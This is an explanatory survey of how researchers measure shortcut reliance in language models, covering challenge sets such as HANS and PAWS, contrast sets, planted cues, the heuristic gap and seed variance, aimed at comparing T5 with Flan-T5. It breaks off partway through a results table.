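# Do scale and instruction tuning reduce shortcut reliance in T5 and Flan-T5 language models?

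## What is a shortcut, and how do T5 and Flan-T5 differ?

A shortcut is a surface cue that usually goes with the right answer. Shortcut reliance is a model's tendency to answer from such a cue when the task calls for understanding the text. T5 is a family of language models that Google introduced in 2019, and Flan-T5 is a later version that Google trained further to follow written instructions. Both come in several sizes, so researchers can use them to test whether larger models or instruction-trained models rely less on shortcuts.

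One much-studied cue is shared words, usually studied through natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The lexical-overlap heuristic is the rule that two texts mean the same, or that one implies the other, when they share most of their words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) pairs the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor advised the lawyer". The premise contains all the hypothesis's words and does imply it, so the heuristic gives the right answer, and the pair is called an aligned example. The premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" also contains all the words of the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors", but doesn't imply it. This pair is a conflicting example, one on which the heuristic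 gives the wrong answer.

A model can learn this rule from ordinary training data. In MNLI, a large NLI dataset that crowd workers helped to write, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), and a model could handle those by adding a second crude rule about negation while keeping the first. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the imbalance to how people write such data, since deleting some words from the premise is a quick way to produce an implied sentence.

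A spurious correlation is a link in the data between a cue and a label. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on that cue and fails where the correlation breaks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, place shortcuts between overfitted rules and the intended rule. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same distribution. A shortcut works on those new examples but fails on examples from a different distribution. The intended rule works on both. In their example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by shape, position or the number of white pixels, and it used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout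 but fell to random guessing once the shapes changed corners.

An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut because it comes from the same source as the training data. Exposing one requires a challenge set, which is built so that a known shortcut fails on many of the items.

### Cues that matter and cues that do not

A label-correlated cue is any surface feature that shifts the odds of a label in the training data. Du and colleagues list negation words (which correlate with "contradiction" in NLI data), overlap between two texts, the position of an answer in a passage, and writing style. Matt Gardner and colleagues came close to calling all such cues spurious in 2021, when they argued that every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task.

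*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy example to show that a word's correlation with a label doesn't establish whether changing the word would change the label. Suppose every review is about pizza or sushi and is positive or negative. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. The chance that a pizza review is positive is then (1 + α)/2, or 90% when α is 0.8, yet swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a given review does not change its sentiment. Conversely, if "was" and "wasn't" appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, neither word alone predicts sentiment, but exchanging one for the other can turn praise into complaint. Eisenstein concludes that identifying which correlations threaten a model's reliability requires knowledge of the task.

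Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this into two quantities. The probability of necessity starts from an example that has both the cue and the label, and asks how likely the label is to change if something else that fits the context replaces the cue:

PN = P(label changes when the cue is replaced | cue present, label present)

The probability of sufficiency starts from an example that has neither, and asks how likely the label is to appear once the cue is added:

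PS = P(label appears when the cue is added | cue absent, label absent)

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a cue as one minus its probability of sufficiency (PS), averaged over contexts. A film director's name in a review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to the label. The same is true of the "!!" that they added to some MNLI hypotheses for an experiment, mostly ones labeled "neutral". Word overlap, however, is often necessary for the label but not sufficient. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", but the implication no longer holds if "actor" in the hypothesis is changed to "teacher". Joshi and colleagues put negation words in the same class as word overlap.

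This affects what counts as improvement. A good model should ignore "!!" altogether, but it should use shared words as a careful human reader does, without relying on them alone. The evidence of a shortcut is that the model answers "implies" when the words match but the meaning does not. A model that changes its answer when someone replaces a shared word is not necessarily using a shortcut, since the replacement can change the meaning.

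### How T5 produces a label

T5 stands for "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer". A transformer is a neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and builds a representation of each one using attention, a weighted average over other tokens. In *Transformer models*, Amatriain, Sankar and colleagues (2024) classify transformers by which parts of the original 2017 design they keep. Encoder-only models such as BERT, in which each token attends to every other token, suit classification. Decoder-only models such as GPT, in which each token attends only to those before it, suit writing text. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads the whole input in both directions, and the decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using the encoder's representations.

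T5 writes the class out as a word, whereas BERT needs an extra layer to turn its representations into a class. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, give an MNLI example in which the input contains the task name, the premise "I hate pigeons" and a hypothesis about feelings of animosity towards pigeons. The correct output is "entailment", meaning that the premise implies the hypothesis. The two sentences share only the word "pigeons", so the overlap rule would miss this example. Raffel and colleagues count any output that is not one of the labels as wrong, but their trained models never produced one.

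Attention by itself ignores word order, so T5 adds a learned signal for the distance between each pair of tokens. This allows T5 models of every size to distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors", which a bag-of-words model cannot do. Whether a T5 model uses this difference depends on its training.

Raffel and colleagues trained five sizes. Later versions call the two largest XL and XXL.

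| Original name | Later name | Parameters | Layers in encoder and in decoder | Feed-forward width | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | about 60 million | 6 each | 2,048 | 8 |
| Base | Base | about 220 million | 12 each | 3,072 | 12 |
| Large | Large | about 770 million | 24 each | 4,096 | 16 |
| 3B | XL | about 2.8 billion | 24 each | 16,384 | 32 |
| 11B | XXL | about 11 billion | 24 each | 65,536 | 128 |

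The original T5 models get both deeper and wider from Small to Large. Above Large, the depth stays at 24 layers, while the feed-forward networks (the part of each layer that transforms tokens one by one) get wider and the number of attention heads increases. Comparing Large with 11B therefore compares models of different widths but the same depth.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes modern large language models as almost exclusively decoder-only, and according to Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, the T5 family accounts for most of the encoder-decoder models that remain. Google still develops encoder-decoder models, and *T5Gemma 2* (2025) presents new ones with up to 4 billion parameters in each half. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained both designs at sizes from about 150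 million to 8 billion parameters and got comparable results after instruction tuning, so weaker performance alone does not explain why the encoder-decoder design lost ground.

### From T5 to Flan-T5

The name "T5" covers several checkpoints, or saved models, that were trained differently. All of them were first trained on span corruption, which replaces about 15% of the tokens in a passage of web text. The tokens are removed in short runs, each replaced by a placeholder, and the model has to generate the missing text.

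Raffel and colleagues pretrained the original T5 checkpoints on a mix of web text and labelled tasks, including MNLI and QQP, a set of question pairs labelled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. An original T5 has therefore been trained on NLI and paraphrase detection before anyone fine-tunes it. In a trial at the Base size, adding the labelled tasks hardly changed ordinary scores. After fine-tuning, the average on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, was 83.11 with the labelled tasks in pretraining and 83.28 without them. Those averages do not separate aligned from conflicting examples, so they do not show whether the early training affects shortcuts.

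The larger T5 models also saw a much smaller share of labelled data in training. Raffel and colleagues sampled each dataset in proportion to its number of examples, up to a cap, but chose a nominal size for the web text by hand. They used 710,000 examples for Small and 133 million for 11B, about 187 times as many. The labelled datasets and the number of training steps were the same for every model. Comparing sizes within the original T5 family therefore means changing both the model's size and its share of labelled data.

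A revised release, T5 1.1, removes this complication. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) reports that it uses no labelled data in pretraining, adjusts the layer widths and has a different activation function inside the layers. However, T5 1.1 was pretrained only to fill gaps, so it never saw intact text or learned to write a natural continuation. When Lester and colleagues froze such models and trained only a short prefix to steer them, the mid-sized ones often failed to produce a valid label and scored zero on many tasks. To fix this, they trained T5 1.1 to continue ordinary passages for up to 100,000 more steps, a tenth as long as the original pretraining. Flan-T5 starts from the resulting model, known as "LM-adapted" T5 or T5-LM, where LM stands for language model.

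Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google made Flan-T5 in 2022 by instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions in natural language. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) published the data in *The Flan Collection* and tested the parts of the training method. The collection merges several earlier ones and adds reasoning, dialogue and programming tasks, for a total of roughly 1,800 tasks and 15 million examples. Templates turn each example into a request. An NLI pair might become a question about whether the second sentence follows from the first, with the possible answers listed. Some templates give only the instruction, while others add a few solved examples before it. For a smaller set of reasoning tasks, the target answer includes a chain of thought, which is the steps written out before the conclusion. The researchers also inverted many tasks, so that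 the model receives an answer and must write the question, and weighted the sources so that no single one would dominate.

Each ingredient has its own effect on general ability. In the 3-billion-parameter model, leaving out the templates with solved examples cut accuracy on familiar tasks from 74.8% to 62.2% when the test prompt contained such examples. Leaving out the inverted tasks lowered the score on MMLU, a set of 57 subject exams, from 50.3% to 41.7% when the prompt contained no solved examples. Longpre and colleagues did not measure shortcut reliance in these trials, so if Flan-T5 turns out to rely less on shortcuts, their results cannot show which ingredient is responsible.

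| Checkpoint | Labelled tasks in pretraining | Training after that | How Flan-T5 differs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | Yes, including MNLI and QQP | None | Layer design, pretraining data, LM adaptation and instruction tuning |
| T5 1.1 | No | None | LM adaptation and instruction tuning |
| T5-LM | No | Up to 100,000 steps of continuing text | Instruction tuning |
| Flan-T5 | No | LM adaptation, then about 1,800 instruction tasks | |

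A comparison of "T5" with Flan-T5 can therefore use either T5-LM or the original T5. Flan-T5 differs from T5-LM, its base checkpoint, only in instruction tuning, so a gap between them is good evidence of what that tuning does. Flan-T5 differs from the original T5 in four or five respects, any of which could produce a gap. The two comparisons also differ in task exposure, which is whether a model was trained on the test's task or dataset before the test. The original T5 and Flan-T5 were both trained on labelled NLI data, but T5-LM was not.

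Researchers must also choose how to test the models. They can fine-tune each model on the labelled data of one task before testing it, which is called single-task fine-tuning, or leave the weights unchanged and put the question in a prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples. Learning a task from such examples is called in-context learning, which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) traces to GPT-3, a decoder-only model with 175 billion parameters. Flan-T5 has been trained to answer prompts of this kind, unlike its base checkpoint. Lester and colleagues tried GPT-3's prompts on LM-adapted T5 and got results far below those of GPT-3 models of similar size. A poor score for the base checkpoint in a prompted comparison may therefore reflect only a failure to interpret the prompt.

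Fine-tuning both models on the same data largely removes that difficulty. When Longpre and colleagues did this on a range of single tasks, Flan-T5 learned faster than T5 and ended with higher scores. But they reported only one overall score per dataset, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from conflicting examples.

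## How can reliance on a shortcut be measured?

A model that relies on a shortcut loses almost no accuracy on a test set that shares the training data's correlations. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 examples that contradict the overlap rule among the 392,702 in MNLI's training set, or about 0.07%. If the development set has the same proportion, six or seven of its 9,815 examples conflict with the rule, and getting them all wrong would lower a model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

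Single words can leave the same kind of gap. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of SNLI, an older NLI dataset, where "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples but often appear in contradictions. This pattern holds in both the training set and the test set, so a model that treats "cat" as a sign of contradiction scores higher on both.

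Testing a model on text from another source is a limited way to measure shortcut reliance. Gupta, Rajendhran et al. (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models, including the five original T5 sizes, and tested them on datasets from other sources. For 14 pairs of training and test sets, at least one model scored over 90% on the training dataset's own test set and lost no more than three points on the other. A small drop like this doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the new dataset can contain the same correlation. Where accuracy does fall, the cause may be unfamiliar topics or vocabulary. To measure reliance on a particular cue, researchers have to deliberately break the link between that cue and the label.

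### Challenge sets: HANS and PAWS

McCoy and colleagues built the HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) challenge set to test whether models rely on the overlap rule or on two narrower versions of it.

| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly implies | Conflicting example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
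| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

Each heuristic has ten templates, five for aligned examples and five for conflicting ones. In one template, the premise is a noun, a preposition, a second noun and a verb, and the hypothesis pairs the second noun with the verb. Filling each template 1,000 times gave 10,000 examples per heuristic and 30,000 in total. Almost any noun in the vocabulary makes sense with any verb, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Each verb also occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in every grammatical pattern the templates need. No example for a broader heuristic also fits a narrower one.

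McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, it got 95% of the aligned overlap examples right and 16% of the conflicting ones. The figures were 99% and 4% for the subsequence heuristic, and 98% and 16% for the constituent heuristic. Accuracy on the conflicting overlap examples varied widely by sentence structure. BERT got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", but none when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

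Anyone reporting a HANS score therefore needs to specify which part it covers. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on their ordinary test, the best results Gupta and colleagues report are 98.9% on the overlap part, 71.2% on the constituent part and 70.3% on the subsequence part.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to paraphrases, using real sentences instead of templates. In QQP, the set of about 400,000 question pairs, only about 1,000 pairs consist of exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. *PAWS* adds pairs that have the same words but different meanings, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A program labels each word in a sentence by its type (a place, a person, an adjective and so on) and then refills the slots with words of the same type from the same sentence. A language model scores the results,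 and the program keeps only the sentences that read nearly as naturally as the original, about 3% of the candidates.

People then corrected or rejected the sentences. Five raters judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so it produced mostly non-paraphrases. To balance the Wikipedia part of the dataset, the researchers translated sentences into German and back, which tends to preserve the meaning but changes some words and their order. Translation worked poorly on Quora questions, so they didn't use it for PAWS-QQP, the part based on QQP. Only 31.3% of the pairs in PAWS-QQP are paraphrases. A BERT model trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP, close to the 31.3% it would get by always answering "paraphrase".

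### The heuristic gap

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, turned such results into a single number, which they call HEUR:

heuristic gap = accuracy on aligned examples − accuracy on conflicting examples

A model that always follows the heuristic gets every aligned example right and every conflicting example wrong, for a gap of 100 points. A model that understands every sentence has a gap of zero, but a model can also have a gap of zero without understanding. Three invented models illustrate this on a test with two possible answers, "implies" and "does not imply", and equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples.

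| Model | Aligned | Conflicting | Heuristic gap | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 10% | 88 points | 54% |
| B | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 80% |
| C | 55% | 53% | 2 points | 54% |

Model B is the only one that can do the task to any useful degree, but ranking by gap alone would put model C first. Model C's gap is small only because it guesses on both kinds of example, and its accuracy is barely above chance. Mean accuracy alone is no better as a guide, because it is 54% for both model A, which nearly always follows the shortcut, and model C, which doesn't follow it at all.

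Counting how often each model answers "implies" makes the difference clearer. Model A gives that answer for 98% of the aligned examples and 90% of the conflicting ones, and model C for 55% and 47%. The two rates differ by 8 points for both models, compared with 60 points for model B. On a balanced test with two answers, the gap depends only on the overall share of "implies" answers (94% for A and 51% for C), and mean accuracy depends only on the difference between the two rates. A model can therefore close its gap by answering "implies" less often, without getting any better at identifying when that answer is right, so the gap has to be read together with accuracy.

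In real models, the gap between accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples can shrink with little gain in mean accuracy. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned the base size of BERT on MNLI and tested it on the overlap part of HANS. After one pass through the training data, it scored 97.3% on aligned examples and 3.6% on conflicting ones. After six passes, it scored 62.0% and 43.5%. The gap fell from 93.7 points to 18.5, but mean accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%. The gap can also be wider for a model that is more accurate on both kinds of example. On PAWS-QQP after one pass, the large version of ELECTRA, another encoder-only model, beat the base version on both aligned examples (98.4% against 89.3%) and conflicting ones (23.9% against 17.5%), but its gap was 2.7 points wider.

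The mean here averages the two accuracies, so it differs from overall accuracy when the test is unbalanced. On PAWS-QQP, a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would get 68.7% overall accuracy, about twice BERT's score, but a mean of 50%.

### Contrast sets and consistency

A contrast set can expose shortcuts that nobody has identified, whereas HANS and PAWS each test for reliance on a cue that researchers already knew about. An expert builds a contrast set by taking items from an existing test set and making small edits that change the right answer but leave most of the surface features in place. In one example from Gardner and colleagues, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase beginning with "with" now describes the demanding instead of the talks, so a program that analyses grammar should attach it to a different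 word.

Formally, a contrast set around an item x is a sample of inputs x′, with their correct labels y′, that lie within some small distance of x:

C(x) ⊂ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

No formula gives the distance d, so in practice the expert judges what counts as a small edit. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. If a set is a pair of items with opposite answers, a model that relies wholly on features the edit left unchanged gives the same answer to both, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. A model that guesses at random also has an accuracy of 50%, but its consistency is 25%. Consistency can therefore reveal reliance on unchanged features when accuracy does not. On the "demanded talks with" sentences, a strong grammar-analysis program scored 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edited versions. If its errors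 on the two versions had been independent, it would have got both right about 30% of the time. Its consistency was 17.3%, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that it had a fixed preference for one attachment and almost never changed it to suit the rest of the phrase.

They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each, usually an encoder-only one. They also tested themselves on four of the datasets, making sure no one answered their own items.

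| Dataset | Model, original → edited | Model's consistency | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 → 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (does a statement support a claim?) | 90.3 → 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what does a passage refer to?) | 70.5 → 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 → 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

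On IMDb, the edits barely lowered human scores, so extra difficulty can't explain the model's drop of nearly ten points. On Quoref, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's drop probably reflects harder questions.

Consistency falls as contrast sets get larger, because a model has to get more items right, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare. A low score also doesn't show which cue is responsible. Gardner and colleagues add that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but, with only a handful of edits, can't show that it is right everywhere. The same limit applies to HANS and PAWS. Gupta and colleagues later tested the largest Flan-T5 on contrast sets and still found its consistency well below its ordinary scores.

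### Planting a cue

In natural text, it is hard to be sure that a cue is irrelevant to the right answer, and word overlap is somewhat relevant. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting a meaningless cue. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews, which are rated from one to five stars.

They removed every existing "honestly", then inserted the word at the start of a randomly chosen sentence with a probability that depended on the rating.

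| Rating | Chance of "honestly" in training | Chance in the reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0% | 100% |
| 2 stars | 25% × λ | 75% |
| 3 stars | 50% × λ | 50% |
| 4 stars | 75% × λ | 25% |
| 5 stars | 100% × λ | 0% |

The number λ sets the strength of the correlation, and they trained models at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Each model then took two tests, one with the training pattern at full strength and one with the pattern reversed. The measure of reliance is the drop between them:

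drop = accuracy with the cue as in training − accuracy with the cue reversed

Suppose that all five ratings are equally common, λ is 1 and a model uses only the word "honestly" to predict the rating. Its best policy is to answer "five stars" when the word is present and "one star" when it is absent. This policy is right 40% of the time on the normal test, twice the rate of random guessing, and never right on the reversed test, so the drop is 40 points. A model that ignores the word has a drop of about zero.

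The researchers planted seven types of cue, the simplest of which was the word "honestly". With this cue and λ at 1, BERT averaged 63.4% over five runs on the normal Yelp test and 36.4% on the reversed one, a drop of 27 points. When they planted the same word in a dataset of short comments labelled by emotion, BERT's score fell from 91.4% to 20.3%. In most cases the drop shrank when the researchers weakened the correlation, which is good evidence that the cue caused it.

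Planting a cue gives firm evidence of cause, but only about how readily a model picks up a new correlation during fine-tuning. It doesn't show which shortcuts an existing checkpoint, such as Flan-T5, has already learned from its instruction data. An inserted word also isn't much like the cues that arise when people write examples. But the method can be extended to later stages of training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) plants cues in either 10% or 90% of the data used to train a model further after pretraining, for instance by ending every sentence with "Amen".

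### Two labels or three

HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", while a model trained on MNLI chooses among "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" because either label often fits the HANS examples. For instance, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, but a reader may take it to suggest that the actor did not.

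They took the model's highest-scoring label and counted it as "non-entailment" if it was "neutral" or "contradiction". Another method is to add the "neutral" and "contradiction" scores and compare the sum with the "entailment" score. A model that gives 40% to "entailment", 35% to "neutral" and 25% to "contradiction" answers "entailment" by the first method and "non-entailment" by the second. The choice made little difference for their models, because one label nearly always had more than half of the probability. It could matter more for a less confident model.

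Merging the labels also changes the scores that guessing produces. A model that picks one of the three labels at random answers "entailment" a third of the time, so it scores 33% on aligned examples and 67% on conflicting ones. Its gap is −33 points, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model has overcome the heuristic.

T5 models also pose a scoring problem because they generate their answers as text. If a scoring program counts any output other than "entailment" as "non-entailment", a model that writes nonsense is marked correct on every conflicting example. The risk is greatest for base checkpoints that receive only a prompt.

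### Random seeds

Two training runs with the same model and data can differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
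|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
| HANS, aligned overlap examples | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, conflicting overlap examples | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the row above) | 0% | 66% | 19% |

The 100 runs score about the same on the ordinary test. On the overlap part of HANS, however, the gap is about 40 points for the run that does best on conflicting examples and about 90 points for the run that does worst. The 16% in the original HANS study came from one model and was about one standard deviation (12 points) below the average of the 100 runs.

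With a spread of that size, the difference between two single runs of the same model has a standard deviation of about 17 points. Averaging three runs on each side, as Gupta and colleagues did, reduces that only to about 10. A comparison of one fine-tuned T5 with one fine-tuned Flan-T5 could therefore show a sizeable gap by chance. These figures come from BERT-base, and T5's spread may differ because T5 has no new classifier to initialise.

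Why don't thousands of test items average the luck away? Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of accuracy on a test of N items into two parts:

variance of accuracy = (sum of each item's own variance + sum of covariances between items) / N²

The covariances are large when a model tends to get items right or wrong together. They accounted for most of the variance between runs on the unstable test sets, and HANS is an extreme case because it repeats each template 1,000 times. If the answers to 1,000 swapped sentences were independent, accuracies around 19% would vary between runs with a standard deviation of just over one point. Across the 100 BERT runs, the standard deviation was 17 points. More runs and more varied sentences would make the measurement more reliable, but more sentences from the same template would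 barely help.

The same study found that accuracy on HANS and similar sets often had little correlation with ordinary accuracy during training. Researchers usually keep the checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy, which may not be the one that relies least on shortcuts.

### Hard tests that look like shortcut tests

A model can fail a challenge set because the sentences are difficult. People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. But they got 75% of the aligned examples and 77% of the conflicting ones right, a gap of −2 points, whereas BERT's gaps were around 80 points or more. Difficulty lowered the crowd workers' scores on both kinds of example about equally, so it is a poor explanation for BERT's much lower scores on the conflicting ones.

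When human scores aren't available, another check is to compare each misleading item with an equally hard control. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. In one test, the researchers paste a sentence onto a picture. The misleading sentence denies that an object is there, and the control sentence agrees that it is. Reliance is the error rate with the misleading sentence minus the error rate with the control sentence, so any errors caused by pasting text over the picture cancel out.

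Testing a model on examples without the cue can also show whether it relies on the cue or just favours one answer. Every HANS example has high word overlap, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets the same score as one that follows the overlap rule. Good accuracy on MNLI shows that a fine-tuned model doesn't always give the same answer, but a prompted model may favour one. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, takes examples in which the cue is present but the label is not the one that usually goes with it, and tests whether the model predicts the usual label more often there than on examples without the cue. If a model wrongly answered "entailment" for 60% of high-overlap pairs and 58% of low-overlap pairs, the overlap would explain hardly any of its errors.

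## Why would a larger model rely less on shortcuts?

The usual explanation has four steps and starts from minority examples, the few training examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

1. The training data contain minority examples, though very few.
2. A model that has learned only the shortcut gets them wrong, so training keeps adjusting the model to handle them as well.
3. The model can either memorise these exceptions or learn the rule behind them. Learning the rule is easier if pretraining has already taught the model to represent what the rule depends on, such as who did what to whom.
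4. Larger pretrained models represent such things better, so a few exceptions are enough for them. A smaller model keeps the shortcut.

Bandel and colleagues cite a minority share of less than 0.1% for NLI, which in MNLI would be fewer than 393 training examples. This fits the 261 exceptions that McCoy and colleagues counted. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727, or about 0.19%, presumably because they matched words more loosely. In QQP, they found 247 pairs that have the same words but are not paraphrases, about 0.07% of the training set.

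Even so few examples can affect training, because their share of the loss grows as the model learns the rest. The loss is a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers, and training reduces its total over all the examples. Suppose that early in training each of the 261 exceptions has a loss of 3 and every other example has a loss of 0.5. The exceptions then make up 0.4% of the total. If the loss on the other examples falls to 0.01 while the exceptions stay at 3, the exceptions make up 17%, and reducing the total further depends increasingly on getting them right.

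These numbers are invented, but Tu and colleagues observed the same order of events when they fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI. They tracked non-entailment pairs in which the premise contained at least 80% of the hypothesis's words. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around the tenth epoch (pass through the training data), compared with the fifth for all examples. Training loss on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

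### Removing the minority examples

Tu and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT with two sizes of RoBERTa, which has the same encoder-only design but was pretrained on ten times as much text. They also trained a BERT-base model without pretraining. They fine-tuned each model for up to 20 epochs, kept the version with the best ordinary accuracy, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

| Model | MNLI | HANS (all three parts) | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
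|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, where chance is 50%, BERT-large scores 8.9 points higher than BERT-base, and RoBERTa-large scores 3.0 points higher than RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa's extra pretraining text has a larger effect than size, since RoBERTa-base scores 11.6 points higher than BERT-base. On PAWS-QQP, neither size nor pretraining has a clear effect, and the model without pretraining does as well as BERT-large.

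The researchers tested whether the gains on HANS came from minority examples by removing non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. The more they removed, the lower every model scored on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause the same drop. With 6.4% of the training data removed by overlap, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, like the models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

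This is good evidence that the models learned from high-overlap exceptions, but 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 examples, far more than 727. Most of those examples must have only partial overlap, and they may also teach a model to use word order. The figure of less than 0.1% therefore probably understates how much useful evidence MNLI contains.

In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP together with three NLI datasets, which raised its accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they repeated the training without the 228 non-paraphrases in QQP that had complete word overlap, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random QQP examples. Most of the gain therefore depended on about 0.06% of QQP. Removing the 727 minority examples from MNLI instead made little more difference than removing random ones. The extra datasets apparently helped the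 model learn more from the exceptions already in QQP.

Larger models gained little on PAWS-QQP, and Tu and colleagues suggest that this is because its patterns take more examples to learn. When they fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS-QQP climbed slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complicated grammar. A few hundred exceptions to the shortcut may be enough for HANS sentences like "The doctors visited the lawyer" but too few for PAWS sentences.

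Of the 727 exceptions, 85% concern the general overlap rule and few concern the narrower subsequence and constituent rules. BERT-base did best on the overlap part of HANS, which fits the explanation. It scored 75.8% there, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. But RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by 11 to 13 points on all three parts, so the benefit of more pretraining text did not depend much on how many exceptions each rule had.

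### Larger models and longer training

Bandel and colleagues studied model size and training time together. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA in base (about 110 million parameters) and large (about 355 million) sizes, along with some smaller versions. They trained each model with six random seeds and reported the median result after one epoch and after six epochs.

The tests included HANS, PAWS-QQP and ALSQA, a new challenge set of 365 questions. In ALSQA, a model has to decide whether a passage answers a question, and the shortcut is to answer yes when the question's words all appear in the passage. Annotators rewrote existing questions in the passage's words without changing their meaning. For example, one passage names the desert and river at California's eastern border with Arizona and says the Mexican border is to the south. It doesn't answer the question "What is at the south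 border with Arizona?", even though the question uses the same words.

The table gives the heuristic gap, with the mean of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples in brackets.

| Test | Model | Epochs | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, overlap part | BERT | 1 | 93.7 (50.5%) | 63.5 (59.4%) |
| | BERT | 6 | 18.5 (52.8%) | 14.6 (75.3%) |
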